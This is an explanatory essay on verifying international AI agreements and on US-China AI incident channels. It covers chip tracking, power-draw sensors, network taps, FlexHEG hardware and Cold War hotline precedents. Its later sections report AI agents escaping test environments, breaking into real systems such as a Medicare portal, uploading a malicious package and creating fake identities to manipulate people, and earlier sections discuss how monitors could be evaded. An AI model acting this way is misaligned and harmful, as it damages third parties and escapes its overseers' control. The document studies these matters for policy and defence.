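The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each had let the other's inspectors watch. Inspectors of an AI agreement would similarly need to confirm that a rival was keeping to a limit without learning everything else about its industry.

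### What INF inspectors could and could not see

Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. In the summer of 1988, inspectors went to the listed sites and counted what was there. They later watched crews burn, blow up or crush the missiles, and returned to make sure that closed bases had stayed closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits, at first 20 a year. A team named the base it wanted to see only after landing in the country, and its hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, a Russian town west of the Urals, and checked what came out of the factory gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

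The treaty set equally detailed limits on what inspectors could see. They could search only buildings and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item, and their escorts took any photographs. Each country could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system from a missile before destroying it, so the other side saw neither. At Votkinsk, the inspectors stayed outside the factory, but the two sides still argued over an X-ray machine at the gate. In 1990, Soviet officials sent several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them.

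The inspection rules of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty worked partly because the main Soviet missile it covered, the SS-20, was about 16 meters long, so inspectors could ignore anything much smaller. The weights of an AI model fit on a few portable drives. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore concentrate on chips, which are much easier to count.

### From declaration to inspection

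Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, follow the same order as the INF Treaty, with declarations first and checks afterward. They cover rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and leave smaller ones alone. In their scheme, a full check has five steps:

1. Companies and governments declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for.
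2. Inspectors look for large groups of chips that nobody has declared.
3. They check that the declared uses account for nearly all the working time of the declared chips.
4. They check that the declared work really happened as described, for example that a company trained a model with the code and data it named.
5. They test whether the declared models, code and data comply with the agreement.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation inside a declared data center but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center. The violator will build a hidden one, and better sensors in the declared data centers will not help inspectors find it.

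The declarations would contain a company's most valuable secrets, including its weights and training code, so inspectors could not simply read them. Baker and colleagues suggest examining them on a computing cluster guarded by both sides, with software that both have approved and that reveals little more than a pass or a fail. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a small demonstration of this approach by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code beforehand. Such software can be written to keep nothing beyond the result, unlike an inspector who remembers what they saw in a missile plant.

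### How many chips a violation takes

A training run of 10²⁷ operations, about 48 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, would need about 290,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 running for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost almost $9 billion, and they would draw about 290 megawatts.

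If the owner secretly diverted 1 percent of these chips, the remaining 99 percent would finish the declared run about a day late. The 2,900 diverted chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations in the same 100 days, roughly half of what it took to train GPT-4. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could leave almost 10 percent of the cluster's working time unexplained and still rule out a violation there. They could leave only 1 percent unexplained under a cap of 10²⁵, and 0.1 percent under the 10²⁴ cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

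In compute accounting, the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can. The owner then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, a cluster might provide about 700 million chip-hours, of which 7 million would be enough for 10²⁵ operations.

The accounting gets harder every year as training becomes more efficient. At the rate that MIRI's draft uses, the number of chips needed for a given ability falls to a third each year:

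| Years after the agreement | Chips needed for the same ability in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 1 | 97,000 | 97 megawatts |
| 2 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 3 | 11,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 4 | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1.2 megawatts |

A little over four years after the agreement, the diverted 1 percent could train a model as capable as the one that first needed the whole cluster. The table assumes that chips do not improve, so in practice the number of chips needed would fall faster. The rate of decline is uncertain. The number would take almost five years to fall below 10,000 if it only halved each year, and about two years if it fell fivefold each year.

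Inspectors enforcing a falling cap would have to look for ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to control the newest abilities long enough for governments and companies to prepare defenses. Slowing the decline would also require rules on chipmaking and perhaps on large experiments with training methods.

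### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors could look for secret data centers or track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips, because data centers may be hard to find and several of them can train one model together. Chip production also depends on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory these need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data center. If they lost track of a factory's output, governments could halt production there.

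After delivery, inspectors could return to count the chips and install cameras to see whether any are removed. They could also check a chip's location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that responds within four milliseconds, there and back, cannot be more than about 400 kilometers from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this location check as new but possible with existing technology, and much less invasive than a visit. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves which chip is responding. The paper also proposes using export controls to try out such methods before they are needed for a treaty.

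Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify the owners of many others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Most of these may have ordinary owners and uses. But if they are comparable to H100s, they would be enough for the 10²⁷ run three times over.

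Satellites can help find large data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-meter container. At the rate in the table, in about three years the example run would need only enough chips to fill the smallest data center that satellites can find.

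These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart plan for an adversary with the money and skills of a major state, which could buy 100,000 H100s for about $3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for efficient training with other groups.

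### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each could in principle cover all the checks, so a cheat who defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip runs | Chips that their owner cannot tamper with unnoticed | Features exist but are probably too weak against a state |
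| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a site | Devices that both sides have vetted | Designs and an early pilot |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Sensors on chips or racks, and a trusted cluster to rerun samples of work | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Safe contact with inspectors, protection and rewards | Usable with little preparation |
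| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to staff | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Capable spy agencies | In use for other treaties |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view. A chip can be designed to start only with approved system software, which then signs a certificate recording the code and data behind each result. But the suspected cheat owns the chip and can work on it in private. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, including those of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Companies usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

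### Reading a chip's power supply

Sensors outside the chip avoid this problem because inspectors can build and guard them separately. Training a model and answering customers' questions draw current in different patterns, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test of whether a sensor can tell them apart. A probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software then separated training from everything else with 97 percent accuracy on models new to it. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, the software caught at least 99 percent of it in three of them, but did worse on the fourth until they added another test.

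That software learned from examples of forbidden work, so it might miss a method of cheating that its designers had not thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used software that learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

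The method needs complete and uncorrupted recordings of permitted work as a baseline. If the inspectors' recordings are incomplete, the software usually raises so many alarms that they notice. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the software can miss hidden training and show no sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and would also need more evidence than the sensor provides. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

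One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of the 290,000 chips in the example produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 33,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips and respond only to patterns. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but that a cheat can blame a malfunction if they accept every excuse. It recommends finding out before deployment what causes false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a focused investigation, closer checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question.

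A power reading is less useful for measuring how much work a chip has done, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing, depending on the type of arithmetic and the data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could not rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work was 116 percent of the chips' declared capacity, which is possible because the chips can do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent.

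Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the declared work themselves under known conditions. Under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to 5.9 percent. In the example cluster, that is equivalent to about 17,000 chips, almost six times the number diverted. Power meters could therefore support a loose cap on very large runs, but a strict cap would need other evidence.

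### Watching what enters and leaves

Network taps could supply some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap designed for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It works a little like the gate at Votkinsk, where inspectors watched the exit without entering the factory.

The device calculates a hash of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same result. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of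 finding at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fiber, so the company can see exactly what the inspectors receive and confirm that it is only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A company could still run undeclared work, but the tap would make it hard to get the results out. The tap needs guards and cameras to ensure that no data leaves by another route, and a reliable way to repeat AI computations exactly.

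Taps between individual chips would reveal more about what the chips are computing. According to Baker and colleagues, the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the networking equipment next to the chips, some of which is built into the same package.

Two companies have begun testing such systems on real equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's project should provide better evidence, because the developers of a security system are poor judges of whether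 a hostile state could break it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would build automatic compliance checks into the hardware around each AI chip. *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two components. The guarantee processor, a small computer, monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip and makes tampering visible.

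To enforce a cap on training, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip, and the processors in a cluster would combine their counts over encrypted connections. Inspectors would learn whether the total was below the cap, but nothing about the model. Governments could change the rules later if enough of the parties named in advance approved.

Checking a chip's past work requires only an enclosure that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. A promise about future work requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip as soon as it detects an attack, because the owner could otherwise break it open and ignore the rules from then on. The device would then enforce the rules as well as monitor compliance, and a government might fear that a rival could use it to switch off the government's data centers. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve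 any such action.

Rivals would also have to trust the device. In *Part III* of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recommend an open design that experts from all sides develop together, justifying each choice. If that proves impossible, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. This might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent.

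Observers would watch production, and laboratories would take apart perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped 2,900 altered devices into the supply, the number diverted in the example, the sample would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance would be only 1 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing the theft of a single model, which might take only one altered device.

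Manufacturers could build FlexHEGs into new chips, or engineers could add them to existing ones, for instance by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. The built-in version would be more secure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting would be faster, but an attacker might be able to separate the device from the chip more easily.

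Engineers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, another forum post, says that no FlexHEG projects were active when it was published and that progress seemed to have stalled because hardware security is expensive to develop and brings in little revenue. A few start-ups were still working on tamper-resistant enclosures.

### Asking people

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of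 the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Interviews work even if nobody wants to confess, because it is hard for many people to tell the same false story. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A country can gather intelligence without the other side's permission, but other governments may be unable to check its findings. It is unknown how well any of these methods would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

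Automated research weakens these methods because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer potential witnesses, though it would still need some people to run the organization and maintain its data centers. Scher adds that AI systems are harder to find than human researchers because they are easy to copy, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

Checks that rely on people matter most for limits on research, where chip accounting is weakest. Scher cites a finding that around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s to develop, and knows of no way to reliably find every such group of chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wanted to be sure of a new method would eventually need a more visible cluster. Many of the 28 ways of checking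 that Scher lists involve employees, documents or code, including international search warrants and AI systems that review a company's code and report only violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has done so.

Chip accounting also misses abilities that a model gains after its main training, so inspectors would have to monitor finished models as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping model weights inside a few secure data centers and closely monitoring their use. This cannot work for an open-weight model, which anyone may already have copied.

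### How long it would take and what it would cost

Published estimates of how long it would take to prepare verification methods range from months to most of a decade, partly because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, and that engineers could design and test one retrofitted version of FlexHEG in less than two years. Most of the other methods they examined would need years of research first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites leading firms' estimates that enclosures able to resist a well-funded state would take 18 months to four years. According to an Oxford University report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), it is possible to verify rules for data centers within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their main tasks would be to install special monitoring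 hardware and build a data center that both sides trust.

Researchers have not yet had that kind of support. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in 2024, and Baker and colleagues expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the 2026 tests cover only single chips and a few racks. The field is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May. Some of them now aim for quicker results. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, proposes a system that governments could add to existing data centers without waiting for new chips.

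The equipment would probably be affordable. Petrie and Aarne think companies might accept 1 to 2 percent in extra costs under normal conditions, 5 percent if regulators required it, and 20 percent with strong political support. Five percent of the $9 billion worth of chips in the example is about $450 million. Installing the equipment would be a large job, since precise accounting could require a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

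Governments that wanted an agreement before the verification technology was ready could partly compensate by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that do not yet exist, and they think many agreements could be verified soon if leaders were determined enough. This is the fastest option, but also the hardest for a government worried about espionage to accept.

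## Confidence-building measures and incident channels

Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. A confidence-building measure changes what each side knows about the other without restricting either side's chips, models or laboratories. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the incident channel that American and Chinese leaders agreed on in September 2026 as such a measure. Lonergan does not count the channel as arms control because it would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and nobody would verify or enforce it. Schelling and Halperin's wider definition of arms control would include it.

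Confidence-building measures help prevent wars that start because a government mistakes an accident or a test for an attack. They do little to prevent a war that one side chooses to start. A hotline, for example, cannot make a rising power keep its promises, so it would not help the declining state in the earlier three-period example.

Rivals who reject limits may still accept these measures because they give up no capability, admit no inspectors and can stop whenever they like. In 1986 the Reagan administration announced that it would no longer observe the limits of SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty. The next year it signed an agreement with Moscow on exchanging notifications. Governments do give up some secrecy, however, and one that benefits from keeping its rival uncertain may be unwilling to do so.

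### Three Cold War measures

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took roughly half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy. Khrushchev later broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles on Radio Moscow, partly to save time. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened that August.

The hotline used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through interpreters. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that text also gave each leader time to read carefully before answering. Each government wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour with harmless texts.

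The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when their leaders exchanged about 20 messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate and told Premier Kosygin over the hotline why they were flying toward the war zone. Soviet forces could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an American intervention. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria.

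The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with dangerous behavior by the American and Soviet navies. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement barred captains from pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in simulated attacks, shining searchlights at their bridges or maneuvering in ways that hindered their formations. The navies passed complaints through their attachés and met every year to review them.

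By American counts, serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Naval officers ran the meetings under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with little publicity and usually kept them going when political relations were poor. The agreement did not settle the disputes behind the encounters. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

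Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices. Officers in both capitals staff the centers day and night and send short messages in fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, so that the other side's radar operators know what they are seeing.

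In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration first used them this way on October 31, 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied responsibility. The equipment worked, but a channel for clearing up misunderstandings could not help much when the sender believed the interference was deliberate.

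Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the centers have a further limit as a model for AI. They work because the government that sends a notice also controls the missile. But private companies run frontier models, so a government may not know about an incident until a company reports it.

### Proposals for AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted Cold War confidence-building measures to military AI. They proposed talks between armed forces, public statements on acceptable uses and exchanges of information about testing. They also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons and vehicles, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Armed forces could mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognized them, and keep them out of certain areas.

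By 2023 companies had released powerful general-purpose models, and interest shifted from drones to software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) reports the results of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held that year. Participants chose six measures that suited these models, and companies could carry out several of them without government involvement.

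| Measure | Proposed in | Form in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 2023 | US-China incident channel, with no published rules |
| Incident sharing | 2023 | State laws in California and New York, Chinese reporting rules and voluntary disclosures by companies |
| Model and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks | 2023 | Common among leading developers, in varying detail |
| Watermarks and records of where content came from | 2023 | Mandatory labels in China since September 2025 and voluntary industry standards |
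| Joint attempts to make models misbehave, and joint crisis exercises | 2023 | Some joint testing among allies, but no announced US-China program |
| Sharing of test methods and results | 2021 and 2023 | A US-China plan to exchange testing practices |
| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | 2021 | None between the United States and China |
| Markings and off-limits areas for autonomous vehicles | 2021 | No general agreement |
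| Human control of nuclear launches | 2021 | A joint US-China statement of November 2024 |

Measures that one company or government can take alone have advanced furthest. Rivals can learn from them too, since anyone can read a system card. But they seldom reveal what a foreign government would most want to know in a crisis, such as whether a particular intrusion was intentional.

Unofficial talks have partly filled the gap. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of these talks to mutual interest rather than trust. In September 2026 two participants published proposals for official rules, which Baptista and Chen (2026) described for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a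 military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China announced their incident channel in separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On September 25, the White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's abbreviation for "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council's text of September 26 has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, but the American version schedules the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese version "in" November.

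*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. If American officials apply the term only to advanced models, a failure in an older AI system that controls trains would be an incident under the Chinese wording but perhaps not under the American.

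The agreement was easier to reach because it covered so little. Before the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The governments also disagree about wider rules. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Two days after the State Council's announcement, a Chinese spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

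In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the channel as a way to give rapid warning of serious AI incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line, which incidents required a warning or what either government should do after receiving one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

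It is also unclear which government should give warning of some incidents. Bessent spoke of each government warning about its own country's models. But if criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the victims do. If the criminals use stolen American weights against a Chinese bank, the US government may know about the theft but not the attack.

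### How a warning could work

The most detailed public design for an incident channel predates the September agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, proposes a voluntary channel for technical facts. Accusations, intelligence and wider disputes about AI would go through other channels. Together with the Cold War record, the proposal suggests how a warning could work from start to finish.

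The governments would first need to define what triggers a warning. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. It would also exclude most intrusions that do no visible damage, although a rival could easily mistake these for espionage. The Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this problem by forbidding specific acts, whether or not anyone got hurt. An AI agreement could similarly require a warning whenever a model enters a government, military or critical infrastructure system in the other country without permission. Theft of a frontier model's weights could also trigger a warning.

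Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send the warning for the United States, with technical help from CAISI, and that the foreign ministry send it for China, with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing has often suspended military contacts during political disputes. Jiang's military hotline would be a more direct way to reach the people who might retaliate. A civilian office could include military staff, as the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center does. Its director comes from the State Department and its deputy director is a senior military officer.

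A warning helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Norway told Russia and other countries in advance that it would launch a research rocket. The notice did not reach Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase.

The message can be short. IAPS recommends a standard text template in a later memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*. Such a template could include the time of the incident, the systems affected, the network addresses the model used and the steps taken to stop it. It could also include the sender's current explanation, with Jiang's three categories as options: accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option lets officials send a warning before they know the cause.

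A deadline would keep companies and governments from waiting for a complete account before they report an AI incident. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing defense telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. For AI incidents, a company might have 24 hours after discovering an intrusion to tell its government, which would then have two hours to send a first message. A fuller report could follow after three days. A warning sent 26 hours after discovery would still be too late to stop two automated systems from attacking each other within minutes, so it would mainly influence what leaders decide afterward.

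The reply could begin with an acknowledgment that commits the receiver to nothing. Freeman and McFarland discuss this idea, which comes from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, and note that it would let a junior official respond without waiting for permission. The acknowledgment should confirm only that the message has arrived. If it also revealed whether the receiver had already noticed the intrusion, a hostile government could send warnings to find out how good its rival's defenses were.

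After that, technical staff could compare records and, if necessary, help each other. An OpenAI agent that had escaped during a test entered systems at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose that the governments review each incident afterward, as the American and Soviet navies did.

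An incident notice needs to tell the victim which of its systems the model entered, but it can leave out the model's weights, full instructions and training methods. Software flaws are harder to handle, because the victim has to know which flaw the model exploited in order to repair its system, and could then use that flaw against others. The sender could tell the software's maker first, so that a repair is ready when the victim learns of the flaw. This would not work for discoveries as sensitive as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026, which nobody can repair quickly.

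The sender could also attach a hash of the model's complete activity log. If the two governments later agreed to examine part of the log, the receiver could check that the sender had not rewritten it. This would not prove that the sender recorded the log honestly in the first place.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

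A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered Australia. If the agent had entered a similar Chinese portal, Washington would probably have had no reason to send a warning under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nobody was in danger. If unauthorized entry had been the trigger instead, OpenAI would have had a day to tell American officials, and Beijing would have received a message about two hours later. The message would have included the name of the portal, the addresses the agent used, the time it stopped, and whether the cause was accidental or under investigation.

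Chinese technicians could have checked much of this in the portal's own records, including whether the activity came from the stated addresses, whether it ended when OpenAI said it did, and which pages the agent opened. Evidence that the agent looked at statistics and left patient records alone would fit OpenAI's account but not prove it, since spies also begin by looking around.

Three months of silence would have made the intrusion look worse. If Chinese technicians had found it in July and traced it to an American AI company, they would have had reason to suspect an operation that someone was trying to hide. How much a deadline could have helped depends on when OpenAI recognized the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone notices the breach, so companies would also have to review what their agents do on the internet, especially during tests.

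### Claude's intrusions during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

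These cases would be harder to explain to a rival than the Medicare breach. The models' task was to find ways to break in, so their behavior would look like an attack in every technical respect. If a Mythos model had entered a Chinese power company's network, the NSA's reported use of Mythos would have given Chinese officials another reason to doubt that the intrusion was a test.

The best evidence of an accident would come from the test itself. Anthropic could show that the model's instructions named invented targets, that the real system merely resembled one of them and that staff ended the test when they noticed. It would also help that Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions in the four cases. Beijing would have to believe that the records were genuine. A hash of them sent with the first warning would help by showing that Anthropic had not invented the explanation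 after Chinese officials complained.

In another case, which came to light in August, an Anthropic model in a British security test created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Human spies use the same methods, so a rival that saw only the messages could not tell whether a model or a spy had sent them. The credibility of a warning would therefore depend almost entirely on the records and reputation of whoever issued it.

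The malicious package also shows the limits of a channel between two governments. Until someone checked the download records, Anthropic could not know which countries had victims. It would have had to warn the repository first, which could remove the package, and the governments would have learned of the danger at the same time as many others.

### Unanswered calls

China's record with crisis lines is poor. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After a midair collision near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. When Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the phone "just rang", a former Pentagon adviser recalled in a report carried by Setopati. In February 2023, Beijing refused a call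 from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

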